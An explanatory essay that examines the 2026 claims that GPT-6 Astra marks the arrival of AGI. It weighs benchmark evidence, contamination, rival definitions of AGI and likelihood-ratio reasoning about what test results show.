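# How to tell whether progress toward artificial general intelligence is real

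## The 2026 claim that AGI has arrived

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, an AI as capable as people across the range of mental work. OpenAI and several other companies say their goal is to build it. Researchers have never settled on an exact definition, and they disagree about how close AGI is, whether recent advances lead toward it, and, lately, whether it already exists. They disagree partly about what the term means and partly about the evidence, particularly how much one can infer from a test result about tasks outside the test.

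The physicist Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on military automation and the risks of technology, but hardly anyone noticed. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) recounts that Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI lab DeepMind, came up with it again around 2002, when a group of researchers needed a book title. The book, which Ben Goertzel co-edited, helped spread the term among researchers who felt that "artificial intelligence" had come to mean anything from chess programs to spam filters.

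### What Brockman and Huang said

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released GPT-6 Astra. Astra is a model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of data to turn inputs, such as questions, into outputs, such as text or computer code. It can also work as an agent, taking a series of actions toward a goal without a person directing each step. In OpenAI's video demonstration, Astra formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while also searching for food and booking a tennis court, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

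OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, closed the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era." In remarks to the press, he left it to readers to decide whether Astra qualified, but added "I think we're there" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*). When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman answered that the term no longer triggered anything in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, and he described AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Before the launch, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he had placed most people's threshold for AGI at the previous model, Astra or the next one. Given that range, presumably nobody at OpenAI had measured where the threshold was.

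Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, made the claim without qualification. "AGI has arrived," he wrote on 6 September, crediting Astra. He was replying to the head of Crusoe, the company that built OpenAI's data centre campus in Texas, and he added that 400,000 more Nvidia chips were on the way. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out that Nvidia had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February. That financial interest does not make Huang's claim false, but he gave no evidence for it. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he had said much the same in March, when, according to TechSpot, he cited the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw. If AGI already existed in March, Astra did not bring it about in September.

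Neither man named a test or a threshold. The Next Web does attribute to Brockman one of OpenAI's own descriptions of AGI, systems that are "generally smarter than humans", but that phrase is vague. Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) which humans it refers to, what the systems are smarter at, and with what tools. OpenAI's charter instead describes AGI as outperforming people at most economically valuable work. Checking that description calls for results on such work, but TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* noted that the launch left out one of the company's own benchmarks of economic work.

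### The tests behind the claim

Most of the public evidence came from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives scores on about forty measures. OpenAI announced that three of them were saturated, meaning that scores are so near the maximum that the benchmark no longer distinguishes between systems. The three are FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems; ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions; and ExploitBench, a test of hacking skill.

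Astra scored far below 100% on other tests in the same table. It got 41.4% on AutomationBench, which OpenAI classes as professional work, and 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 got 65.0%. Fable 5.1 also led by 65.7 to 61.2 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of several tests. The exam and the index are two of the broader measures OpenAI chose to publish, and Astra's lower scores on them make it harder to see why Astra in particular would mark the arrival of AGI.

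Every such number depends on the harness, the software around the model during a test, which controls what the model sees, remembers and can use. ARC Prize, the foundation behind ARC-AGI-3, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another. A comparison with people also depends on the human baseline, the measured performance of a stated group. ARC Prize recruited members of the public and set the baseline for each level at the median number of moves among those who finished it, which excludes people who gave up.

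A week after the launch, the AGI Society, a research association with its own conference and journal, compared Astra's results with the tests for general intelligence that researchers had proposed over the decades. The society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) starts by acknowledging that no empirical test of AGI is generally accepted. Astra's results cover only some of the many proposed tests.

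The results come mostly from recent tests that a model can take on a computer, covering mathematics, desktop software use, programming, browsing, security and science questions. The Society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models for two older proposals, Alan Turing's Imitation Game and the Lovelace Test. The first requires a machine to converse as a person would, and the second requires it to create something that its designers cannot explain through its design. Nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the other dimensions that researchers had proposed. The Society's list also includes robotics, driving and the coffee test. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* explains that a machine passes the coffee test when it can enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. None of the forty or so measures in OpenAI's table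 involves a robot or a vehicle.

A test that nobody has run isn't evidence for or against Astra, and some of the missing tests may matter little. Someone who limits AGI to mental work, for example, can arguably ignore the coffee test. But with these tests missing, the claim that AGI had arrived went well beyond what anyone had checked.

Within days of the two statements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The proof was still subject to independent scrutiny when the Society wrote. The Society pointed out that, by OpenAI's account, an internal model more capable than Astra had produced the proof, and Astra had then formalised and verified it. On that account, the proof itself should not be counted among Astra's achievements.

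### Three claims inside one

To get from a benchmark table to "AGI has arrived", a person has to accept three claims:

- **The score is accurate.** This system, under these conditions, got this result.
- **The ability extends to new tasks.** Whatever produced the score also works on problems that were not in the test.
- **The extension brings AGI closer.** Doing well on those further problems is a step toward the general capability that the word describes.

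ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn a known software vulnerability into a working exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to attack the software. Astra scored 100%, against 78.5% for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. There is no particular reason to doubt the figure, but OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards that make the released version refuse such work, and it reported the best score at any effort setting.

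However, people write about known vulnerabilities and publish the fixes, so a model may have been trained on that material. The presence of test material, or close copies of it, in a model's training data is called contamination. OpenAI was also concerned about this and built a second set from vulnerabilities of the previous three months, on which Astra scored 39.0%. The perfect score was accurate, but it was a poor guide to how Astra would do with flaws that weren't in its training data.

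It is unclear how much of the 61-point drop comes from contamination, since the newer vulnerabilities may be harder or the scoring stricter. Some of Astra's ability did carry over to the recent vulnerabilities. Its success rate on them was about seven times GPT-5.6 Sol's 5.5%, and during the test it found and used two vulnerabilities that nobody had known about. The older benchmark therefore overstated Astra's skill while obscuring most of its lead over its predecessor.

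Suppose Astra had also scored 100% on the recent set. That would show that its ability extends to new vulnerabilities, but not that AGI was any closer. A program could in principle write an exploit for every flaw in every piece of software and do nothing else. It would be superhuman but narrow, like the pocket calculator in Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. Whether better exploit-writing is a step toward AGI depends on what else improved and how AGI is defined. OpenAI's charter defines it in terms of economically valuable work, and exploit-writing is a tiny part of that. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. By that definition, it matters how much training Astra needed to become a good hacker, which the score doesn't measure.

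### Where sceptics and supporters disagreed

Hardly any prominent critics disputed the scores. ARC Prize, which had run the test itself, called the result meaningful progress towards generalisation. But it declined to call Astra AGI, because ARC-AGI-3 has fixed rules and closed-ended goals and so leaves out much of the complexity of the real world. The Next Web reported that ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that the evidence for AGI was not there yet.

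Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry's claims, called the model impressive and probably a genuine advance in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). He was especially pleased that it built symbolic descriptions of unfamiliar games, an approach he had promoted for years. But he wrote that nobody outside OpenAI knew how robust that capability was. He expected it to hold up best where a computer can check the answer, and to struggle with open-ended tasks in the real world. He also complained that enthusiasts had received early access and sceptics had not, which is a fair reason to discount the early praise. He asked for results on the ten tasks from his 2024 bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage; as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded on any of them.

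Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales made a bolder prediction, telling Information Age he was confident that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. He may well be right, but such failures might not show that Astra falls short of AGI. A system could fail at a few very easy tasks and still do most mental work as well as people do. Whether that system counts as AGI again depends on the definition.

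Goertzel, who helped popularise the term AGI, had been using Astra himself. He told Musser that it did only what he could do on his own, but faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. His point about creativity bears on whether Astra is AGI, but his other point seems weaker, since an AI could match people without doing anything Goertzel cannot. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, objected that a truly intelligent system should not have to train on the entire internet first.

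Some people agreed that AGI had arrived but disagreed with Brockman about when. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and the computer scientist Peter Norvig had argued in 2023 that AGI was already here. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that it came with the first large language models, because mastering language let a single system take on an open-ended range of tasks, even if it did some of them badly. He considers generality separate from level of ability, and thinks Astra raised the level. The consultancy Forrester took a related position. Its *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accuses independent critics of raising the standard for AGI toward superintelligence, meaning ability far beyond any human's, and complains that several of Marcus's ten tasks test for superintelligence instead. It also criticizes Huang, quoting Marcus's reply that Huang had offered "no evidence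 and no definitions" and agreeing that Huang's post sounded more like marketing than measurement.

Agüera y Arcas and Bach could agree on every measurement of Astra and still disagree about AGI, because one judges a system by the range of tasks it can attempt and the other by how efficiently it learns. Huxiu is therefore wrong to infer that AGI has not arrived from the premise that people would have stopped arguing if it had.

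OpenAI's leadership did not treat "AGI" as a technical finding either. The Next Web observed that OpenAI left the term out of the launch posts on its official account, and Information Age reported that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently dismissed AGI as an "irrelevant marketing term". Johnson told Information Age that, on the public evidence, she did not believe Astra had achieved AGI, because no definition or measure was stable enough to judge it by. Her reason supports a more neutral conclusion, that nobody can say whether Astra is AGI without a stable definition.

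## Progress toward a target that nobody has agreed to define

If nobody can say whether Astra is AGI without a stable definition, perhaps nobody can say whether AI is getting closer to AGI either. That argument has two premises:

1. To know whether something is progress toward a target, a person has to know what the target is.
2. AGI has no agreed definition.

If both are true, claims of progress toward AGI are meaningless. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues for a strong form of this view, that "AGI" is undefined until the speaker specifies the range of tasks.

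The second premise is true, but the first is too strong, because telling which of two systems is closer to a target takes less information than saying exactly where the target is. How much of the conclusion holds depends on how the definitions differ.

### Five definitions and what counts as progress on each

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...". By this definition, AI progresses when it outperforms people at a larger share of such work, by whatever method. But the charter doesn't specify which tasks qualify or what "most" means, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out. "Most" could refer to tasks, hours or wages, and a system that mastered a few very well-paid professions would look much closer to AGI by wages than by hours. When Altman restated OpenAI's mission in April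 in *Our principles* (2026), he kept the term AGI but left out the definition.

ARC Prize defines AGI by how efficiently a system learns, drawing on the work of its co-founder François Chollet. He thinks it is a mistake to measure skill at all, because a developer can raise it with enough training data. He formally defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, taking into account what it knew at the start, how much experience it needed and how far the tasks differ from that experience. Progress, by this definition, means that systems can learn more from less. If two systems become equally good at an unfamiliar job, one after ten attempts and the other after ten thousand, they are equally useful from then on, but Chollet would call the fast learner far more intelligent.

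Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, reviewed nine earlier definitions for Google DeepMind and then proposed a scale instead of a single threshold. They grade a system by performance, meaning how it compares with people at a task, and by generality, meaning the range of tasks on which it performs that well. A general system gets the highest level that it reaches on most cognitive tasks:

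| Level | Performance required |
|---|---|
| Emerging AGI | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| Competent AGI | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| Expert AGI | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| Exceptional AGI | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| Artificial superintelligence | Better than all humans |

The comparison group is people who have the relevant skill, so for a writing task in English it is people fluent in English. Progress means reaching a higher percentile of that group or covering more tasks. A system doesn't have to perform physical tasks, but it must be able to learn new skills and ask for help when needed. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues placed ChatGPT and its competitors at the Emerging level and placed no public system higher. They didn't specify which tasks to use or how many a system must cover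 to count as general, a gap noted in Scientific American.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) specifies the tasks. It defines AGI as a system that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its 33 authors include Gary Marcus and the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio. The test covers ten domains of ability, each worth 10% of the total, taken from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification that psychologists derived from a century of human test results. A score of 100% means AGI, so progress under this definition is a rise in the total. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%.

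The total depends on debatable choices. Hendrycks and colleagues call their weights one of many reasonable configurations and recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the sum. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system could score nine points for processing speed while unable to store any new memories, and *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to letting strengths make up for weaknesses. The standard is also higher than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests, since 100% requires mastery of every domain, which many people with degrees lack.

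DeepMind's newer proposal has no total. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, list ten faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions such as planning, problem solving and social cognition. Their protocol has three stages:

1. Test the AI system on tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, to prevent contamination, and an independent party should check them and the results.
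2. Give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school.
3. For each faculty, work out what percentage of the people the system outperforms.

A system below the human median on even one faculty would probably struggle with some real-world tasks. A system above the median on all ten would match at least half the sample on each. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anyone in the sample, though Burnell and colleagues would still want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions. Under this framework, progress means a rise in one of the ten percentiles.

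So far this is only a plan for measuring progress. The paper illustrates it only with hypothetical systems, because good tests for several of the faculties didn't exist. Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, announced a contest with $200,000 in prizes for designing tests of five of the ten faculties: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

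### Vagueness and ambiguity

A word is vague if it has no sharp boundary. "Tall" is vague because there is no exact height at which a person becomes tall. A word is ambiguous if it has several meanings. For example, "bank" can mean the side of a river or a place to keep money.

A vague target does little harm to claims of progress. A growing child is getting closer to being tall, even though nobody can name the day the child becomes tall. An ambiguous target is a more serious problem. For example, the question of whether a walker is getting closer to "the bank" may have no answer until someone specifies the riverbank or the building, unless both lie in the same direction.

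"AGI" is vague because its definitions use words such as "most" and don't specify which humans AI is being compared with. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, note that the companies' definitions could refer to the best human at each task, a randomly chosen one or an average. The term is also ambiguous because its definitions measure different things. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, says that the Levels of AGI, the ten-domain score and Chollet's learning efficiency are three different quantities, not three estimates of the same one.

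To show that the difference matters, Aguilera Briones tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against several kinds of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim passed under a definition based purely on task performance, but failed under DeepMind's levels, the ten-domain score and learning efficiency. There was too little evidence about AI replacing workers to decide under OpenAI's economic definition. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did all the scoring alone, so the exact verdicts deserve some caution, but different definitions can clearly lead to different verdicts on the same system.

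Morris and colleagues place many of the rival definitions on a single scale. The 2023 claim by Agüera y Arcas and Norvig that language models were already AGI corresponds to Emerging AGI. Shane Legg's definition, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can, corresponds to Competent AGI, and OpenAI's to Exceptional AGI. If that is right, much of the dispute comes from vagueness about where to draw a line on a shared scale. I think this works fairly well for definitions based on performance but badly for Chollet's, which is based on learning efficiency, because two systems with identical performance can differ enormously in how efficiently they learned.

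Definitions that look alike can also conflict. Hendrycks and colleagues list ten abilities, as do Burnell and colleagues, but speed is worth 10% of the score in the first framework and isn't among the ten abilities in the second. The frameworks also treat tools differently. If a developer connects a model with poor memory to a search engine, its results might well improve under the second framework, because Burnell and colleagues want to test the whole system, including built-in tools. Hendrycks and colleagues regard such a tool as a workaround that hides a defect in the model's memory.

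Even a single company can have more than one target. Besides the definition in its charter, OpenAI reportedly agreed with Microsoft that AGI meant systems that could generate $100 billion in profits. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that a narrow technology such as the iPhone can earn billions without having general intelligence. A price rise could also bring a company closer to the $100 billion threshold without any change in its AI.

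### Comparing systems when definitions disagree

Take an older AI system and two possible successors, and score each from 0 to 100 on three definitions. The figures are invented:

| Definition | Older system | Successor A | Successor B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economically valuable work | 20 | 35 | 35 |
| Learning efficiency | 30 | 30 | 15 |
| Breadth of cognitive ability | 40 | 55 | 55 |

Successor A is at least as good as the older system on all three definitions and better on two. People who disagree about how much weight each definition deserves can therefore still agree that A is closer to AGI, unless some of them put all the weight on learning efficiency, where the two systems tie.

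Successor B gains 15 points each on work and breadth but loses 15 on learning. If the weights add up to 1 and learning has weight *w*, the overall change is 15(1 − *w*) − 15*w*, or 15 − 30*w*. B is ahead if learning has less than half the weight and behind if it has more. With equal weights B gains 5 points, but it loses 9 if learning has a weight of 0.8. Two people could accept every number in the table and still disagree about whether B is progress. The calculation also assumes that a point of learning efficiency is comparable with a point of economic work, which is hard to justify. The verdict on A doesn't need that assumption because it depends only on how the systems rank on each definition.

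GPT-4 and GPT-5 are a real example of the simpler case, at least across the ten domains of Hendrycks and colleagues. Each domain is worth up to 10 points:

| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
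| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 scored higher than GPT-4 in seven domains and the same in the other three, so no choice of weights puts GPT-4 ahead. The weights do affect the size of the improvement. Doubling the weight of the three memory domains, for example, changes the totals to about 25% for GPT-4 and 50% for GPT-5. A person who cared only about memory storage, memory retrieval and speed would see no improvement.

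This is good evidence of progress on one definition, but it doesn't cover all of them. The table doesn't show how much training data GPT-5 needed, which is what Chollet would ask about. The two models tied on speed, but GPT-5 often took a long time to answer in its "thinking" mode, so GPT-4 might have done better on a test of total response time. There is no comparable figure for Astra. Hendrycks and colleagues' project page still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026, shortly before Astra's release.

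The lack of an agreed definition undermines some claims of progress toward AGI but not others. If a new system is at least as good as earlier ones on every serious definition and better on some, it is closer to AGI in any sense people are likely to mean. If the definitions disagree about whether it is better, a claim of progress is incomplete until the speaker chooses one definition or decides how much weight to give each.

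### The drive to the Bay Area

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compares progress toward AGI to a drive to the Bay Area. From far away, the direction is clear even if nobody has settled where the Bay Area begins, but disputes about the boundary grow as the car gets closer. The LessWrong post *Disagreement on AGI suggests it's near* uses a holiday in New York to make a similar argument. The travellers easily agree to buy plane tickets, and only later find out that some meant the state and others the city, or that they want to see different Broadway shows.

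This is a good answer to the claim that progress requires knowing exactly what the target is, as simple geometry shows. Suppose all the places that people might mean lie within a circle of radius *r*, and the car is outside it, at distance *d* from the centre. The directions from the car to any two of those places differ by at most 2 arcsin(*r*/*d*). When *d* is ten times *r*, the maximum is about 11 degrees, so driving toward one place brings the car closer to all of them. When *d* is twice *r*, the maximum is 60 degrees, and from inside the circle two of the places can lie in opposite directions.

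The comparison assumes that the rival definitions are close together relative to the distance still to go. That was more plausible when all AI was narrow. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related concepts. The term was useful when every version of AGI was a long way off in roughly the same direction. If AI had then advanced from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a human, it might have met all the definitions at about the same time. Instead, it far exceeds people at some tasks and falls short at others, so there could be long gaps between meeting one definition and the next. Toner thinks today's systems are already inside the cloud, so the term no longer points in a clear direction.

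Irving's comparison also assumes that the road goes all the way to San Francisco. A driver can get steadily closer to the city and then reach a bay with no bridge. Similarly, a method of building AI could improve results on every definition of AGI for years and then stall, so past progress doesn't show that the method will get there.

The LessWrong post also makes a much weaker argument, that AGI must be near because people disagree so much about whether it has arrived. One commenter replied that people also disagree heavily about what the second coming will look like, so by the same reasoning it must be near too. People can disagree because a concept is confused or because money depends on the answer, and neither reason implies that AGI is near. Disputes over definitions also began long before capable AI. Aguilera Briones cites a survey from about two decades ago that had already collected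 more than seventy definitions of intelligence.

### Rejecting the target, or declaring it reached

Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, denies that there is a target. "There's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural," she told Scientific American in 2024. She argues that different problems need different abilities, which can conflict. The rapid changes in young children's minds, for instance, let them learn quickly and flexibly but also make them poor long-term planners. She expects similar trade-offs in machines.

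*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that people are good at only some of the tasks an intelligence could in principle perform, so a machine that matched them wouldn't be truly general either.

The point about human limits is mostly about the word "general", since a machine that could do the whole range of human mental work would be just as remarkable under another name. Gopnik's trade-offs are a bigger problem for claims of progress. If improving one ability usually made another worse, few new systems would be at least as good as their predecessors on everything, and most comparisons would depend on how much weight each ability was given. The scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5 are some evidence against this, since no domain's score fell, although the slower answers may be the kind of trade-off she describes.

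Other researchers accept that AGI might mean something but want the field to stop aiming at it. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) describes six "traps" that talk of AGI makes worse. The shared word creates an illusion of consensus. Vague goals encourage bad science, because vague claims are hard to refute. Supposedly technical definitions contain hidden value judgements, such as the choice of economic value as the measure. Incentives or luck can decide which goals researchers pursue. The promise of a general tool lets developers put off deciding what it is for. Experts from other fields and the people the technology affects get little say.

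They recommend pursuing many specific goals instead of one, and involving more people in choosing them. They admit that a better definition of AGI might avoid these traps. But they think that even a good definition would keep the field focused on a single goal, and that the term has too much cultural baggage to help anyone separate hype from reality.

They make a strong case for reporting specific abilities separately, and the comparison of GPT-4 with GPT-5 would lose nothing if it left out the term AGI. The case for dropping the concept entirely is weaker. Benjamin Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, also prefers more precise milestones, such as AI that can automate AI research, but he explains why the human level still matters. An AI that can do only some of what people do remains a tool that makes them more productive, while one that can do almost everything could act more like an addition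 to the workforce, with very different economic effects. Tracking separate goals could miss the importance of having all those abilities in one system.

AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* argues that AGI marks no sudden change in AI systems or their effects, and that a company's announcement of AGI would give businesses and policymakers no reason to act. Todd and AI Snake Oil disagree about what would follow from AGI, and a better definition wouldn't settle that disagreement.

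Four academics at the University of California, San Diego, argued in *Nature* in 2026 that current language models are already AGI. They are the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin, the linguist Leon Bergen and the philosopher and data scientist David Danks. According to Erika Johnson's account for the university, they take general intelligence to mean competence across many domains, with real depth in each. They reject several other requirements as unfair. An AI doesn't have to be perfect or able to do everything, they say, because no person is, and it doesn't need a body, a humanlike mind or superhuman ability.

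Their evidence comes in three tiers of increasing difficulty. The first is basic literacy and ordinary conversation, as in the Turing test. In a 2025 experiment, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. The second is expert performance, including gold-medal results at academic olympiads and PhD-level problems in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which hardly any people achieve. The four authors hold that leading models have passed the first two tiers, and that nobody would ask more of a person. Chen says that current LLMs possess general intelligence insofar as individual humans do.

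They are right that many critics hold AI to a standard that no individual meets. But comparing AI with individuals also counts against their own view. A person who can't do a job can usually learn it over weeks or months, while GPT-5 scored zero for storing new long-term memories. Todd checked the models of early 2026 against four prominent definitions and concluded that they met none. Todd also listed several things at which the models were still worse than almost everyone, including managing a project that lasts more than a couple of days and learning from experience for more than about a week. Later models may have closed some of those gaps.

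The disagreement is largely about whether general intelligence includes the ability to keep learning or only the range of things a system can already do. Chen and his colleagues treat demands for instant learning as excessive, which is fair, but learning over months is a much more modest demand. If they are still right that AGI had already been reached, improvements since then have been progress beyond it. GPT-5 would still be ahead of GPT-4, and people would still have to test the next model to know what it could do.

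## What makes a result count as evidence

GPT-5's lead over GPT-4 on the ten-domain test doesn't alone show whether GPT-5 would do as well on other tasks. The scores are evidence of broader ability only to the extent that GPT-5 would have been unlikely to get them without it.

A result is evidence for a hypothesis if it is more probable when that hypothesis is true than when a rival is. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result under the hypothesis divided by its probability under the rival. If the ratio is 1, the result is not evidence for either one, however impressive it looks.

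"It is AGI" is hard to test, because people with different definitions expect different results from an AGI. Two narrower hypotheses make clearer predictions:

- **Broad ability:** the system will do about as well on new kinds of task as on the kinds in the test.
- **Narrow ability:** the system does well only on the kinds of task its developer trained it for.

Some systems fall in between, as Astra did when part of its hacking skill carried over to recent vulnerabilities. But much of the argument about AGI is over which hypothesis is closer to the truth. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a reply by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus to an essay in *Nature*, argues that claims that AGI has arrived confuse high benchmark scores with real-world flexibility. In other words, they think a system with narrow ability could have got the same scores.

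### Working the numbers

Suppose someone gives broad ability a 20% chance, which is odds of 1 to 4. A system then passes a test. To update, the person multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio. The figures below are invented:

| | Test of familiar tasks | Test of unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of passing with broad ability | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Chance of passing with narrow ability | 0.6 | 0.1 |
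| Likelihood ratio | 1.5 | 9 |
| New odds | 1.5 to 4 | 9 to 4 |
| New probability of broad ability | 27% | 69% |

A system with broad ability would probably pass a test made of either familiar or unfamiliar tasks. Passing the unfamiliar test is much stronger evidence of broad ability only because a system with narrow ability would usually fail it. A narrow system might pass the familiar test because, for example, its training data included the test questions (contamination).

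These probabilities have to be estimated, and two people's estimates may be very different. But the estimates at least make the disagreement more specific. Someone who thinks 0.6 is too high can look for systems that passed the test and see how they did elsewhere.

Passing ten tests may not be much stronger evidence of broad ability than passing one, because the results may not be independent. If they were independent, and each was 1.5 times as likely for a system with broad ability as for one without it, the combined ratio would be 1.5^10, or about 58. That would raise the probability of broad ability from 20% to 94%.

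Benchmark results are rarely independent. The same model takes all the tests, and its developer may have trained it on tasks similar to those in each one. If a model with narrow ability passes one programming test because it was trained on a million programming problems, it will probably pass the next one for the same reason.

The ratio for each further result therefore has to take the earlier results into account. Suppose a system that has passed one test has a 0.95 chance of passing each of the others if its ability is broad, and a 0.93 chance if it is narrow. The ratio for each further pass is then only about 1.02. The combined ratio for all ten passes is about 1.8, which raises the probability to 31%, barely more than the 27% from one test. A single test would be more informative if a narrow system would probably fail it even after passing the other ten.

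### Chess and the AI effect

In 1958 the AI pioneers Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellect. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining around 200 million positions a second, but it could only play chess.

Suppose a researcher had estimated that a machine would have a 0.9 chance of winning if it had general intelligence and a 0.05 chance if it didn't. The ratio of those chances is 18, so a win would raise the probability that the machine had general intelligence from 20% to 82%. The 0.9 might have been right, but the 0.05 was much too low, because a machine with enough computing power and no general intelligence was also very likely to win. The true ratio was close to 1, so the victory was hardly any evidence of general intelligence.

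People mistakenly but understandably expected a computer that played chess well to be generally intelligent. Until then every good chess player had been a person, and people who can plan many moves ahead can also do many other things. *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* lists computer vision, language understanding and driving as other areas where narrow systems made significant progress, and notes that few people now consider the best of those systems generally intelligent.

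The "AI effect" is people's tendency to decide, once a machine can do a task, that the task never required intelligence. AI companies and their supporters often complain that critics are moving the goalposts. Sometimes the complaint is fair, but sometimes, as with chess, people have learned that the test was a poor proxy for what they cared about.

To tell moving the goalposts from learning from a result, it helps to check whether the person stated the criterion before the result. A critic moves the goalposts by naming a test and then quietly replacing it with a harder one after a machine passes. A critic who admits the test was a poor one, explains why, and names the next test before anyone has taken it is learning from the result. A critic who never endorsed the original test hasn't moved the goalposts. Supporters can also move them, by choosing a definition of AGI after seeing what the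 latest model can do.

Stating a criterion early doesn't make it a good one, of course. Researchers named chess decades in advance.

### Three recent disputes

The mathematician Daniel Litt was recently in much the same position as the chess researchers. In March 2025 he gave the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu three-to-one odds that, by 2030, AI would not be able to write number theory papers on its own as good as those in the *Annals of Mathematics*, a top journal. Litt conceded in August 2026, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*. No AI had yet written such a paper, but after OpenAI released ten new results, he expected one very soon.

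Litt told Be Giant that he had assumed a model that could produce one *Annals* paper could produce any of them. Instead, the models were doing high-quality work in "a fairly small sliver" of mathematics. He thinks they still lack many of a mathematician's skills and make up for this with superhuman abilities, such as knowing far more. So Litt had overestimated how much an *Annals* paper would show about general mathematical skill, but he didn't use that to excuse having underestimated the speed of progress.

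Forrester accused Marcus of moving the goalposts by helping write the ten-domain definition of AGI and then shifting the debate to the ten tasks in his bet with Brundage. But the tasks came first. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, by Marcus and Brundage, listed them on 30 December 2024, and the definition dates from 2025, so Marcus didn't invent the tasks in response to Astra. A fairer complaint would be that he has endorsed two standards and was applying the harder one.

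Forrester also deserves credit for stating its criteria early, in August 2025, but meeting them is weak evidence of generality. They allow the first stage of AGI to work within a specific domain under close supervision, so a fairly narrow system could meet them. Forrester admits that Astra loses what it learns at the end of a session and that Astra's ability to collaborate is "the thin leg".

The third dispute is about the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved in November with Anthropic's AI, Claude. *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (Marcus, 2026) called this amazing but compared it to Deep Blue's victory. Marcus argued that the proof needed months of guidance from Alpöge and relied on Lean, a system that checks proofs, and on a library of over two million lines of mathematics written for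 Lean. Medicine and business have nothing similar.

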